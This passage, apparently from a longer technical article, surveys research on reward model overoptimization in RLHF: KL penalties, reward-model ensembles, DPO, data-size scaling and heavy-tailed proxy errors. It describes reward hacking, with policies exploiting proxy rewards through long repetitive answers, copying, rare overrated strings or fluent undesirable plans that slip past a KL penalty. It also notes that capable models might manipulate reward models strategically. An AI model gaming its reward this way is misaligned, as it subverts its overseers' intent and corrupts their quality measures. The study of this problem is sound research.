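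Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping also slows drift if the implementation is well tuned. Many small runs had faulty code or unstable updates and couldn't rely on this protection, so an explicit penalty could help them more than it did at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues also caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Human ratings of finished policies show why people kept using the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports poor ratings with a KL coefficient of either 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. With no penalty, the policy may go past the peak in quality, and with a very strong one, it hardly changes. Early stopping, which the trlX researchers relied on, can serve the same purpose if someone knows when to stop. Choosing either the coefficient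 or the stopping point requires some measure of quality other than the reward being optimized.

### A replication with small open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project supplied the gold scores. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

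The gold score again rose and then fell. The overoptimized PPO policies wrote very long, highly repetitive answers, apparently because the reward model scored longer answers higher regardless of content. In this case, measured overoptimization came with repetition that resembles that in the early small-model runs.

With noisy labels and a single reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.2 stopped the decline but eliminated much of the improvement. Coste and colleagues got better results by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combining their scores conservatively.

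Suppose four of the five models score a strange text at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score an ordinary text at 1.5. The strange text has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. If the program uses the lowest score instead, the ordinary text ranks higher, with 1.5 compared with 1. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the strange text drops to 0 and the ordinary text stays at 1.5.

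Using the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting the variance of its scores reduced overoptimization even without a KL penalty. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented overoptimization with no noticeable loss of quality, and a run of 10,000 steps remained stable. However, an ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. If all five reward models overrated long answers, the lowest score for those answers would also be too high.

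Test accuracy didn't reliably predict which reward models would fail. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss were equally robust. But in best-of-n tests by Coste and colleagues, the reward model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. Coste and colleagues estimated KL from half the squared log-ratio, so their distances aren't directly comparable with those in Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper.

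### Updating the reward model

The fitted law can also estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the constants from the earlier example and d at 4.5, moving from one stage to two adds about 1.2 to the gold score. Moving from two to four adds another 1.2, so each extra round of ratings contributes less than the one before. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail once the stages become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimization, but with diminishing returns.

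*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares retraining the reward model with tuning the KL penalty. As a policy changes, the comparisons used to train its reward model become less representative of what it writes, so the method retrains the reward model with a correction for this mismatch. Tuning the KL coefficient improved the gold score of ordinary PPO, but the corrected reward model gave a higher best score and a better score at a given KL. These results suggest that the penalty mainly determines how far a policy moves along the curve of gold score against KL, while a better reward model can raise the curve.

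### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling new text. When the policy π is optimal under the KL penalty, the reward equals β · log(π/ρ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where β is the KL coefficient. DPO therefore trains the policy to raise this log-ratio term for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

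In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related algorithms on Reddit summarization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL penalty was weak, many 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of an epoch.

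The reinforcement-learning law from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The data therefore confirm that win rate rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't show which of these two formulas is right.

These results also show that training only on a fixed set of answers isn't enough to prevent overoptimization. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy makes A relative to B. If the starting model gives them equal probability, any policy that does the same has the lowest possible loss, even if it puts almost all of its probability on a third answer, C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods move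 probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately and drifted furthest, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect. The two results may be compatible. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model, and small proxy reward models also did badly in the 2022 experiments. The smaller models also relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the win rates but didn't remove the decline.

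### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from the reference model.

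Their argument treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they provide no information about any others. If only a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

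OpenAI used 5,000 comparisons for its 2019 style tasks and 60,000 for summarization. With an illustrative p of 1%, the useful KL budget would be about 4.6 nats with 5,000 comparisons and 7.1 with 60,000. Twelve times as much data would therefore raise the limit on the gain by about a quarter, from 3.0 to 3.8 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also reweighted those answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels,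 √log M fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin.

The experiment strongly supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons, because every prompt contributed 300 pairs and larger datasets therefore covered more prompts. The smallest covered two and the largest covered 1,000, so part of the improvement may have come from a wider range of topics. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies with PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the budgets in this example aren't suitable as KL targets in TRL.

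### Exploits that stay close to the reference model

Reward errors can have a large influence even when the KL is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extremely large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose one text in a million from the reference model gets a mistaken score of 1,000, and the other scores are near zero. A policy that writes such texts 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL is only about 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of its output is unchanged. If the scores have an even heavier tail, the average reward can grow without limit while the KL shrinks toward zero and the text gets no better on average. If texts scoring 1,000 instead had a probability of e^−1000 under the reference model, writing them 1% of the time would give a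 KL of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of quality, provided that quality has no upper limit and the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. That independence is doubtful in practice, because a reward model that overrates length, for instance, makes errors that depend on the text.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so the danger from heavy tails probably didn't affect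 those models. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

A policy can also exploit a reward with fluent text and without an extreme score. Suppose the reference model follows an undesirable plan in one answer out of 1,000. A policy that always follows the plan, and otherwise writes as the reference model would when following it, has a total KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per answer, regardless of length. Over 500 tokens, that averages 0.014 nats per token, and at a β of 0.05 it reduces the reward by about 0.35. Gibberish at 5 nats per token would have a KL of 2,500 nats over the same length, reducing the reward by 125.

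The penalty therefore preserves ordinary sentences much more strongly than it preserves their purpose. The copying summarizers are a simple example of a fluent exploit that shows no sign of planning. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and they warned that the fitted laws might break down for models that could.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to the reference model. Limited data can't establish what people would never do, so a model trained to imitate them leaves some probability on actions that no person would take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that always chooses that action has a KL of 6.9 nats from the reference model, although its KL from people's true behavior would be infinite.

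The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, and summarizes this approach as "Don't do anything I might never do". With high probability, the imitator assigns an action no more probability than the trusted person would, so a penalty measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the person. The frozen GPT-2 in a TRL run has no such guarantee and cannot ask for help.
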